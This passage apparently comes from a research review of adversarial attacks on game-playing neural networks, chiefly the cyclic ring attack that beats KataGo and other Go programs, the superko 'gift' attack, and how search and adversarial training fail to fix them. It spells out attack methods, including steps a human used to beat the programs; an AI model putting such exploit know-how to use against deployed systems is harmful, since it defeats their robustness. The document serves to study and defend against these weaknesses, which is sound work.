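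KataGo evaluates the position as won, so it doesn't defend. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before White captures the ring. In some games, the estimate swings between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat before it settles.

In Leela's forgotten chess puzzles, the value network usually recognised the win one move later. KataGo's evaluation stays wrong for many moves, so a short search is much less likely to correct it. We don't know whether KataGo's network predicts the coming moves correctly but misevaluates the resulting position, or fails to represent those moves at all.

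Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. The adversary had completed or nearly completed a ring in every game. In four, it missed a chance to capture the ring, in some cases because its search assumed that KataGo would not defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another group. These moves might mean that KataGo had detected the danger, but most of them are also natural moves for finishing off a won game.

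The adversary stakes so much on one capture that it tends to win or lose by a wide margin. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, shows ten games against the defended KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points.

### Why a novice can beat the adversary

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, played the cyclic adversary twice and won both games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team then put the adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games in a month. Its rank settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

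Under the Elo rating system, a 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 points above it. KataGo is itself far stronger than the best professionals, so if strength were a single quantity, the adversary would easily beat any amateur.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and novices beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues took this circular pattern as evidence of a genuine exploit. Training the adversary with little compute would not have been enough evidence on its own, because a more efficient training method might also produce a stronger player than KataGo with a fraction of the compute.

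Two links in the circle are somewhat uncertain. The adversary did not play humans on equal terms, because it modelled them as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have changed much, because the adversary does poorly even against some other KataGo networks. The claim that KataGo beats professionals also rests partly on comparisons between programs. The main comparison is with ELF OpenGo, another Go program, which won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Estimating KataGo's strength this way assumes that ratings carry over from one opponent to the next, and the cyclic attack shows that this can fail. But the estimated gap is very large, with KataGo at 512 visits more than 600 points above the top-ranked human.

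The robots produced a similar circle. The adversary beat the normal runner, the normal runner did better than the blinded one against ordinary blockers, and the blinded runner beat the adversary. The circle in Go is more surprising, because Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that such circles become rarer in real games as players get stronger.

### Does the attack work on other programs?

An adversary trained against one network may learn to exploit only that network. There is some evidence of this even among versions of KataGo. The cyclic adversary worked well against the final network and one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a very early one. The pass adversary became more specialised as it trained. Its win rate stayed near 100% against the final network but fell to about 22% against the earlier network it had first trained against.

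Wang and colleagues then ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two Go programs it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, a program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits. It won 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. These rates are low and rest on only 13 wins, but a novice-level player should have no chance against either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search predicted their moves with KataGo's network, so its predictions were often wrong.

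The results with a human attacker are much stronger. Pelrine studied the adversary's games, learned the method, and used it without computer help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. According to *Human games*, a page of the team's records, he also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on the server and had no connection to the researchers. In the game he lost, he also captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

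He then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three stones, then five, then nine, and won each time. A professional given nine stones would beat any human or program almost every time. By move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine had encircled a group of the program's stones but left many gaps. The program could easily have made its stones safe or captured some of his, but it did neither. By move 227 it had lost the group and resigned.

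*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online forum post, describes the steps for other players. The attacker lets the program surround one of the attacker's groups inside the program's territory, then loosely surrounds the program's stones and starts to fill their liberties. The attacker may seem too slow based on a count of liberties, but the program tends to play elsewhere, often making the small, unhurried moves typical of a program that is far ahead. The post's title makes sense if "superhuman" means that no prepared human can beat the program, although KataGo remains far stronger than any person against ordinary opponents.

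A computer found the attack, and Pelrine only carried it out. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. People can use the attack easily, but this doesn't show that they would have discovered it.

The attack is easy to teach because it doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves, unlike some older weaknesses of Go programs, such as errors in very complicated openings. Another known weakness is the ladder, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board by repeatedly putting it in atari. Each side has only one reasonable move at every step, but the chase can last for dozens of moves, and the result depends on the stones at the far end. Go programs sometimes misjudge ladders even with thousands of visits. This looks more like a limit on distance, similar to the Sokoban network's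 failure in long corridors. KataGo avoids the problem by feeding its network the result of a hand-written ladder calculation.

No comparable patch was available for rings. Other players have since used the cyclic attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, as vulnerable. Pelrine has also learned a later variant that beats a version of KataGo trained to resist the original attack.

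## Why do Go networks misjudge ring-shaped groups?

During the cyclic attack, KataGo often puts its chance of winning above 99% until about one move before the adversary captures the ring. Wang and colleagues measured the error in these estimates over whole games, with KataGo using 4,096 search visits per move. They calculated −ln p, where p is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. This measure is 0.69 for a program that rates the game even, and 4.6 for one that is 99% sure of the wrong winner.

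In the games KataGo lost, the measure stayed well above its normal self-play level for most of the game. It came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end, probably because the ring was usually gone by then and play continued. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

KataGo has a winning position until it misses its last chance to save the ring, so a high estimate before then is correct if both sides go on to play well. In 25 lost games from matches with less search, the last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. During those moves, KataGo usually still predicts a win even though its position is lost. Before the last chance passes, its mistake is to ignore a threat that it could easily answer.

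### Breaking the ring

The error depends on whether the ring is complete. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. One pair comes from a game between a human attacker and KataGo, and differs only in the colour of a single stone. Changing that stone alters the score by at most one point and doesn't affect any group's liberties or safety, or the best next moves, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluate the two positions very differently.

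David Wu, who created KataGo, described similar tests in an online discussion in 2023. When he broke the ring but kept the enemy group inside it surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay inside or outside. What misleads the network is therefore that the group closes on itself, not that it surrounds another group. (The ring need not be quite complete, since KataGo has also misjudged one with a single stone missing.)

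To find where the error arises, Wang and colleagues ran the network without search on both positions of a pair and compared the activations. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board, and no earlier layer showed a comparable pattern. The same channels stood out in a pair built by hand and, less strongly, in one where the ring was safe. They did not stand out when the researchers changed a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, so they seem to respond to the ring rather than to any small change.

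The researchers also compared nine versions of the network on a position with a ring. The two newest had trained partly on games that started with rings on the board. All nine had similar activations up to about layer 11, but from around layer 21 the two newest differed sharply from the others. In layer 26, the newest version differed from the original mainly in the same few channels that changed when the ring was broken, so retraining and breaking the ring had similar effects on the network's computation.

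These channels may not cause the error. The differences between versions begin several layers earlier, so the researchers suggest that layer 26 may only reflect an earlier problem. A signal that covers the whole board could also summarize who is winning, in which case it would change whenever the evaluation did. Wang and colleagues did not copy the channels from one position into the other, as researchers did with activation patching in chess, so it is unknown whether changing them would correct the evaluation.

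### A count that goes round and round

KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines the information at a point with that of the points next to it. Information from the far end of a group therefore has to travel from stone to stone over many layers. Wu suggests that the network has learned to add up liberties along the way. For example, a stone that receives a count of three from the east and has one liberty of its own would pass a count of four to the west.

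This rule works for groups shaped like a line or a branching tree, because every count eventually reaches an end. A ring has no end, so the count can go round again and include the same liberties a second time unless the network also keeps track of which ones it has already counted.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that a ring has four sides, and that the north and south sides touch one liberty each while the east and west sides touch none. The group has two liberties. A count starts at the north side and travels clockwise, and each side adds its own liberties to it:

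| Lap | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

If the ring were broken between west and north, the count would stop at the correct value, 2. In the closed ring it reaches 6 on the third lap, so a group that the opponent could capture in two moves looks fairly safe. Counting a single eye twice would be worse, because the group would then look impossible to capture. This example only illustrates the idea, and Wu has no direct evidence that KataGo's network contains such a rule.

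He does argue that training might produce one, because a rule that keeps track of what it has counted needs more of the network's capacity and is harder to learn. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that follows connections from point to point and forget to mark the points already visited. Such code works on trees but fails on loops. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can recognise them.

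This explanation may not be literally true, because Wang and colleagues note that KataGo already contains ordinary code that counts liberties and gives the results to the network. The network therefore has less need to count them from stone to stone. It may instead be double counting something else that makes a group safe, such as its eyes or the number of moves an opponent would realistically need to capture it. Wu says he is more than 70% confident in the general idea, even if the details are wrong.

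### A network without convolutions

To test whether convolutions cause these errors, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer instead. The transformer divides the board into patches of 2 × 2 points, and its attention heads can move information between any two patches in a single layer, so it doesn't have to pass a count from neighbour to neighbour.

They trained the program from scratch by self-play, starting with a 4-layer network and moving to 8 layers and then 16. Each larger network first learned from the games of the smaller ones. The training took 563 GPU-days, less than 3% of the GPU-days used to train the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked.

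The resulting program was weaker than KataGo but still very strong. Its estimated rating was 3863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any human had reached (3877), and 3974 with 65,536 visits. It also won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. This further training took 409 GPU-days, less than the transformer's own training, but the adversary's training in total took more than four times as many GPU-days as the transformer's.

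*Vision transformer*, a page on the research team's website, describes one of these games. The transformer completed its ring at move 248, and seven moves later it captured the adversary's group inside, which is the usual human defence against the attack. But the adversary played back into the empty space and built a new group there. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

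The transformer's failures on small boards suggest that the problem isn't having too few layers (16) to analyse a whole board. Information has less far to travel on a small board, so a transformer limited by its depth should do much better there. But the adversary also beat it on 13 × 13 boards, and the researchers built an 11 × 11 position with a ring that the transformer misjudged even with 512 visits. They accept that a much deeper transformer might still do better.

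For comparison, they trained a convolutional network with the same settings. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the flaw that adversary exploited is not unique to transformers. In both networks, the weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of fading as the networks grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of play, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust.

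Tseng and colleagues show that a network can have the weakness without convolutions. They conclude that convolutions do not cause it, but their result refutes only part of Wu's explanation. A transformer could also learn to add up counts without keeping track of what it has counted, because that rule is simpler in any architecture. Before the experiment, Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

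### A mixed network

Architecture seems to make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) introduced ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. The paper compared a ten-block version, with three transformer blocks, to a purely convolutional network of the same depth. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players.

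Both networks also learned to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from 1 (Black) to −1 (White). The researchers tested these predictions on the rings in 24 games that the cyclic adversary had played against KataGo. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet, where the maximum is 4. If every prediction had been exactly 1 or −1, these errors would mean the networks were wrong about 65% and 27% of the points.

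The networks then played the adversary 30 times from each of the 24 games, starting from positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded 70.4% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.9% against ResTNet. Both networks had learned from the same games, so the difference probably comes from the architecture. The gap may partly reflect general strength, since ResTNet also did better in ordinary games, but Tseng and colleagues found that their networks became more vulnerable as they got stronger.

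The 23.9% is not comparable with the transformer's 78% because ResTNet learned from human games instead of self-play, and Ju and colleagues did not train the adversary further against it. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe until an adversary trained against it, so ResTNet could be much weaker than it appeared in this test.

### Too few rings to learn from

All these networks had few chances to learn about rings. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that is not already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years. A rule that fails only on such rings would therefore work in more than 99.9% of games, so training would do little to correct it.

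Self-play could make the problem worse, and Tseng and colleagues consider it a likely remaining cause. If a ring appears and both players' networks wrongly rate it as safe, the attacking side has no reason to surround it, so the ring survives and its owner probably wins. The result seems to confirm the wrong estimate, so training reinforces it.

Several observations suggest that Go networks misjudge rings because they lack experience with them. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another program modelled on AlphaZero, and all three badly misjudged rings. After KataGo began playing a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions with rings, its predictions in many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

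Similarly, the transformer lost one of its games against professionals after falling behind in a complicated corner opening that earlier Go programs had also played badly. KataGo had learned to handle this opening from specially constructed positions, which the transformer's training did not include.

The adversary's network is convolutional and has about a million parameters, compared with 47 million for the KataGo network it beats. Yet it learned to set up and capture rings after training on many games that contained them, so even a small convolutional network can learn something useful about rings. But it may have learned only to recognize when KataGo fails to defend them, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the adversary sometimes misjudges rings too.

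Self-play can't be the only cause, because the convolutional network that Ju and colleagues tested had learned from human games and still misjudged rings. Vulnerable rings are rare in both human and self-play games, so a lack of examples is the better-supported explanation. Self-play may matter mainly because it produces few such examples.

A lack of examples explains why errors about rings go uncorrected, but not why different programs all tend to overestimate the safety of rings. Wu's hypothesis would explain this shared error, since counting liberties or eyes more than once always makes a group look safer. The two explanations are compatible, and Wu combines them.

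### Lookahead or evaluation?

KataGo's network might fail to represent the moves that lead to the capture, or it might represent them but wrongly rate the ring as safe. Its confidence during the game fits both explanations. Confidence would drop just before the capture if the network looked only one or two moves ahead, or if it looked further ahead but rated the ring as safe until its last liberties were disappearing.

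The paired positions suggest that the network evaluates the ring-shaped group wrongly. Breaking the ring doesn't change the group's liberties or the best next moves, so seeing the capture should require about the same depth of lookahead in both positions. A simple limit on depth would affect both, but the network misjudges only the position with the ring. Lookahead could still be failing, because a network that has already rated a group as safe might not compute the moves that capture it.

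It is just as hard to tell whether the complete program's mistakes come from its networks or its search. In six of the games that Wang and colleagues examined, KataGo searched with 1,600 visits and missed its last chance to save the ring, three moves before the capture. A search of that size can easily reach three moves deep. But if the value network rates every position in that sequence as a win for KataGo and the policy network assigns the capturing moves little probability, the search will give them few visits.

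To separate the two possibilities, researchers would need to run tests inside the network, like those on Leela Chess Zero, using positions with rings. Wang and colleagues compared activations but did not look for future moves in them, and neither Tseng and colleagues nor Ju and colleagues tested this. In the discussion where Wu set out his hypothesis, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network said they had not studied this attack in particular. Any link between the Go attacks and learned lookahead is therefore an inference.

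Ju and colleagues ran the closest test, using ladders, the long diagonal chases that Go programs also find difficult. They trained a probe on each of their two networks to predict whether the chased group would escape. With equal numbers of escapes and captures in the data, the probes were right 59% of the time for the convolutional network and 80% for ResTNet, so ResTNet contains more information about how a ladder ends. But it could get this information by checking which stones lie on the ladder's diagonal path, without representing any of the moves in between.

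## Does more search correct the network's errors?

With unlimited search, a program would follow every line to the end of the game and never make a mistake. Wang and colleagues point out that no computer can do this in Go. A real search covers a tiny part of the game tree. The policy network largely determines which moves the search examines, and the value network evaluates most of the positions it reaches. If both networks are wrong about the same line of play, a much longer search may still make the same mistake.

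Most of the evidence comes from programs that combine a network with explicit search. The exception is the Sokoban network, where extra computation means running the same network for longer.

### How long a search can overlook a good move

The PUCT rule gives each move a bonus proportional to its probability under the policy network. Suppose that c is 1.5, that the policy network gives the correct move a probability of 0.001, and that the search initially values this move 0.5 below the favourite. The search first tries the move when the bonus makes up the difference:

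1.5 · 0.001 · √N = 0.5

This gives √N ≈ 333, so N is roughly 110,000 visits. The same calculation for other cases, including the favourite's own small bonus, gives:

| Probability of the correct move | First tried if valued 0.1 below | First tried if valued 0.5 below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 10 visits | about 25 visits |
| 0.01 | about 190 | about 1,300 |
| 0.001 | about 6,300 | about 110,000 |
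| 0.0001 | about 460,000 | about 11 million |

If the value network rates the new position as winning, the move's average value rises immediately and the search soon concentrates on it. If the network instead rates the position 0.5 below the favourite, the move gets another visit only each time √N grows by a further 333. After ten million total visits, the correct move has received about nine.

The search takes far longer to find two such moves in a row than to find one. Suppose the first move wins only because of a second move, which also has a probability of 0.001 and an initial value 0.5 below the favourite in its own position. The search must visit that position about 110,000 times before it tries the second move. Until then the first move looks bad, so it gets very few of the visits at the root. The whole search needs more than 10¹⁵ visits to reach the second move, or over 40 years at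 a million visits per second.

Real engines explore more than the search in this example. By default, Leela flattens the policy network's probabilities before it searches, which would raise the example's 0.001 to about 0.006. The search would then try the first move after about 3,000 visits and the second after about 30 billion. Leela also increases c as visits accumulate, which lowers both figures further. The random noise used in self-play training doesn't help, because Leela leaves it out in normal play, as Sandmann and colleagues note.

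### Forgotten chess puzzles

Search has a good chance of correcting Leela's errors on forgotten puzzles, in which the winning move ranks first at an earlier layer but not in the output. The policy network still gives the winning move a median probability of 15.9%, so a search usually tries it within about ten visits. The value network then tends to correctly rate the new position as good.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the complete program on all 8,648 forgotten puzzles and counted how often it played the correct first move. They also tested a version that took its move probabilities from layer 13, just before the last layer, and kept the usual value network. For comparison, they ran this version on the puzzles that Leela's policy network solves by itself.

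| Visits | Forgotten puzzles, normal Leela | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 policy | Solved puzzles, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

The first 0% occurs because the researchers selected puzzles that the policy network fails. Search corrects more than half of these failures within eight visits and nearly all of them within 2,048. But the last layer slows the correction. Normal Leela needs 32 visits to do about as well as the layer 13 version does with eight. On the solved puzzles, the last layer's advantage nearly disappears after a few dozen visits.

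When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it missed the solution in a few of the forgotten puzzles (49). Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in each of them. In most, the value network rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave that move few visits.

The selection also excludes some of the hardest cases. The researchers kept only puzzles in which the network would find the player's later moves, so the search had to get past only one underrated move by the player. These results provide little evidence about whether search can handle an attack whose refutation requires several moves that the network underrates.

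### Contradictory evaluations

Search also reduces the contradictions that Fluri and colleagues found in Leela, such as different evaluations for a chess position and its mirror image, but slowly. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 visits, reduced the number of failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. The relation between failures and visits was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

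A straight line on such a plot means that each eightfold increase in search removes about the same share of the remaining failures. If the trend continued, cutting failures by 99% would take between 160 and 6,000 times as much search. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers measured only part of that range.

The tested positions also weren't chosen to defeat a longer search. The consistency checks can't detect an error that Leela makes on both versions of a position, so they may miss the errors that search is least able to correct.

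### KataGo with up to a billion visits

The cyclic attack is a much harder test. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo more search and played 50 games at each setting. The adversary, still using 600 visits, won 82% of games against KataGo with one million visits and 72% against KataGo with ten million.

Search clearly helps, but with only 50 games per setting, the last tenfold increase may have made no difference. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% at one million visits and about 58% to 84% at ten million. The researchers also had to split the larger search across 1,024 parallel threads, compared with 10 for the smaller one. More threads tend to weaken play at a given number of visits, so the ten-million-visit result may understate how much search helps.

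Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. For comparison, ELF OpenGo used 80,000 when it beat top professionals.

The adversary's win rate may fall for reasons other than KataGo understanding rings better when it searches more. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies without accounting for KataGo's search, so its predictions become less accurate as the search grows. An older version of the adversary did better when it predicted each reply with a full search. KataGo may also form fewer rings when it searches more. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who dislikes mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, without being any better at recognising them.

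To avoid these problems, the researchers examined individual positions. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. The team then ran KataGo with more search on these positions and on six others in which the adversary could capture the ring just three moves after KataGo's last chance.

| Visits | Correct move in the ten positions | Correct move in the six three-move traps |
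|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo solved the remaining three-move trap with 2.5 million visits but not with one million. These results are better evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement, because the position stays the same and only the amount of search changes. The correction can still be inefficient, since some traps only three moves deep required hundreds of thousands of visits. A few underrated moves could cause this, as in the PUCT example, but the researchers did not report the probabilities that KataGo's network gave the moves in these lines.

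The ten positions came from games against an older adversary that had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final adversary trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits and seems to have learned to set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in 25 games with less search. The gap was at least five moves in every ten-million-visit game. Part of the difference may come from selection, because KataGo with more search would avoid the shorter traps and win those games.

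Finally, the researchers took five random games that KataGo had lost with one million visits and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to win. It still chose a losing move in all five. Five positions can't tell us how often this happens, but they do show that some of KataGo's errors survive about a hundred times as much search as computer tournaments typically use. (Tseng and colleagues have since won games against a retrained KataGo that used 65,536 visits.)

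### More thinking time in Sokoban

The DRC, the recurrent network that plays Sokoban, has no explicit search, but researchers can give it more computation by showing it the same board several times before it moves. In each of these thinking steps, the network updates its internal state and can improve its plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%, but the rate declined slightly with more than 16 steps. The extra time mainly prevented early mistakes. Without it, the network failed some levels that it could otherwise solve. In those levels, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, before its plan covered the remaining boxes.

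The network also learned to gain computing time by sometimes walking in a loop without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Most of these loops start within the first five steps of a level, and giving the network six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these early loops. The plan that a probe read from the network was usually worse at the start of a loop than at the same stage of other levels, but it improved faster than usual during the loop.

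The researchers tested this explanation by training versions of the network that could also stand still, at a lower penalty than moving. The lower this penalty was, the more the network stood still instead of walking, but the total time it spent on both stayed about the same. So most of the loops seem to serve as thinking time, though a few may be accidents.

Explicit search simulates pushes under the actual rules, while thinking steps only reapply the network's learned procedure. Extra thinking steps can therefore finish an incomplete plan, but they give the network no independent way to check it. In the long zigzag corridors, more thinking steps did not help.

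### A card game in which search made an agent harder to exploit

The studies of KataGo mostly measure how a fixed adversary performs as the victim searches more. A stricter test is to train a new adversary against the searching program. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) does this in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game built for AI competitions. Players can't see each other's hands or the order of the decks, which leaves about 2¹⁰¹ possibilities for the hidden cards at the start of a battle.

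The reigning champion, ByteRL, chooses each action with a neural network and no search. Rubin built an agent from a policy network and a value network and added a search, though not MCTS. The agent generates many plans for its whole turn and keeps the most promising ones. It then samples possible versions of the opponent's hidden cards. For each plan and each version, it simulates one turn by the opponent and scores the result with the value network. It carries out the plan with the highest average score.

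The method is called unsound because it analyses each sampled version as if all the cards were visible, which can lead to bad decisions even with unlimited time. It might therefore seem easy to exploit.

In ordinary play, an agent trained without any of ByteRL's games won 51.35% of 10,000 games against ByteRL when it used search, compared with 26.8% when the same network played without it. Most of the benefit came from building a complete plan for the turn and evaluating the result. Considering more plans kept helping, but sampling more than 32 versions of the hidden cards or looking further ahead did not.

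Rubin then trained a separate attacker against each of three fixed agents until its win rate levelled off:

| Agent under attack | Score against ByteRL | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL, no search | about 50% | 90.1% |
| Search with 16 sampled versions | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search with 64 sampled versions | 56.6% | 69.3% |

ByteRL and the first search agent look evenly matched, but their attackers' win rates differ by 28 percentage points. As in Go, strength in ordinary games was a poor predictor of how well an agent would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

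But it is unclear how much of the 28 points comes from search. Rubin didn't attack the search agent's network with search switched off, so some of the difference could come from the network. The two columns also use different settings, because the search agents knew which cards were in the opponent's deck during the attacks, but the 50.5% score comes from games in which the agent had to guess. When it knew the cards, a search agent scored 59.6% against ByteRL, so the two were not quite evenly matched under the conditions of the attack.

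Rubin trained only one attacker per agent, so the higher figure for 64 samples may be due to chance and isn't enough to show that more sampling makes an agent easier to exploit. The attackers still won most of their games against both search agents, and a better attacker might win more. Rubin did not attack the strongest version of the agent, which searches much more.

### When search helps

Search corrects the network's errors best when the refutation is short and ends in a result that the rules decide. The clearest example is KataGo's premature passes, which lose the game within two half-moves. With only 16 visits, KataGo won 92% of games against the pass adversary, even when the adversary used its more accurate model of KataGo's replies.

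Very crude attacks stopped working with even less search. Wang and colleagues tested a scripted opponent that plays random moves around the edge of the board. It won 45% of its games as White against KataGo's policy network, and every game against an older version. None of the scripted opponents did well once KataGo used four visits. KataGo's losses with less search probably also came mostly from passing too early, because they largely disappeared when the researchers prevented this.

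The cyclic attack takes longer to refute, so in the meantime the search has to rely on a value network that tends to rate the ring as safe.

The policy network must also give some probability to the important moves, including the opponent's. It usually does in Leela's forgotten puzzles. Even then, the value network must rate the winning position as winning when the search reaches it, and it failed to do so in most of the 49 puzzles that the training search missed.

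Search needs an accurate way to work out what each move does. Chess and Go programs have the exact rules, and Rubin's agent has a simulator that works out the effects of each card. The rules and the simulator provide information that the network may have learned badly or not at all. The Sokoban network has no such simulator, so running it for longer can't reveal that it has learned the effect of a push incorrectly.

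A program's confidence is a poor guide to how much search a position needs. KataGo was almost certain of winning when it passed too early, an error that a few more visits would have corrected. It was also almost certain of winning when its rings were in danger, and a billion visits were not always enough to correct that error.

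## Does adversarial training make the networks robust?

Explicit search can work around a network's errors, but it leaves the network itself unchanged. Adversarial training tries to remove the errors by adding positions or opponents that defeat the program to its training. Tseng and colleagues studied two forms of it in Go, in work they posted in 2024 and published in 2025. Both forms stopped the attacks they trained against, but newly trained attackers then beat the retrained programs. (Their other defence, a vision transformer, failed too.)

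This evidence concerns complete Go programs. The researchers did not test whether retraining changed any learned lookahead inside the networks.

### Three standards of robustness

Even an excellent program loses some games, so Tseng and colleagues proposed three definitions of robustness that a Go program could realistically meet.

The first, human robustness, means that the program makes no losing blunder that a person would have avoided. To define this precisely, the researchers imagine an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's moves to a player of ordinary skill. The program fails if that player would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The observer chooses which moves to hand over because a person who had to spot the danger alone might need to be a stronger player overall than the program.

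The word "intentionally" excludes lucky moves. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but can accidentally spoil a cyclic attack. The definition also needs a specified set of opponents, since no program could meet it against an imaginary opponent that resigns whenever a human takes over.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games without using more computation per move than the victim. The true minimum is unknown because nobody can try every way of training an adversary, but each successful attack gives an upper limit. Even without an attack, the computation used to train the victim is an upper limit for winning half the games, because repeating that training would produce an equal player. The researchers therefore often express the computation used in an attack as a share of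 the computation used to train the victim.

Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's results improve as it searches more. For comparison, the researchers also measured how quickly extra visits help a program against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. If the same extra visits help much less against an adversary, more search is a poor remedy for the weakness the adversary exploits.

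### Teaching KataGo about rings

Wu began adding positions from the cyclic attack to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions, which he had written by hand. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of vulnerable ring. Games that start with the attack well under way are more likely than ordinary self-play games to end in a capture, and a capture gives the network a result that contradicts its estimate.

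The original adversary soon stopped working. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, records 2,000 games between it and a KataGo network from May 2023. The network won 94.1% of them without search, whereas KataGo had previously lost every game to the same adversary under that condition.

But this was a fixed attack, trained before the defence existed. When Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it won 47% of 400 games against the network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but built them near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

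Tseng and colleagues next attacked KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, which had received more than twice as much adversarial training as the previous target. They trained an adversary against successive KataGo networks over several months, and it eventually won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536. The adversary almost always built the same shape inside the ring, so the researchers suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer ways to attack.

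In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to the training data. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the May network, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The new adversary made KataGo form larger, more elongated rings.

A different adversary produced each of the win rates at 4,096 visits, so the rise from 47% to 65% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. The last adversary also did better than the previous adversary against the December network at 65,536 visits, winning 35% of games instead of 27% even though it had not trained against that network, so the earlier adversary's attack was not the best available.

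*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, describes how Pelrine learned both of the newer ring attacks and beat the December 2023 network with them. The attack with the fixed inner shape took more than 20 attempts against KataGo at 512 visits. KataGo kept responding to the danger in time, so he made its last chance to save the ring coincide with a threat to capture some stones attached to the ring. The attack with the larger ring was easier and worked at 4,096 visits after two failures.

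### The gift attack

One of the new attacks doesn't involve rings. To encourage it to explore, Tseng and colleagues started its training from an early version of the original adversary, saved before that adversary had learned the cyclic attack. The new attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and the researchers estimate that the network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

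The attack depends on positional superko, a rule that prevents endless repetition by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Suppose KataGo has a single stone inside the adversary's area and adds a second one next to it. The adversary then captures both by playing one stone. KataGo can't legally recapture that stone, because doing so would put a single KataGo stone back where the first one stood and return the whole board to how it was before KataGo added the second.

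The adversary makes the fate of a dead group depend on this exchange. Because KataGo can't recapture, the group gets its second eye and lives. The gift would be pointless even without the superko rule, since KataGo would gain nothing from returning to the same position.

In one game on the website, KataGo estimates its winning chances at 98% by move 24. It first offers two stones at move 206, when this is still harmless, and repeats the offer several times. After move 263, the adversary's group at the top has one eye and needs only one more such offer to survive. KataGo makes it at move 344. It does the same on the left side at move 366, and the adversary wins by 10.5 points.

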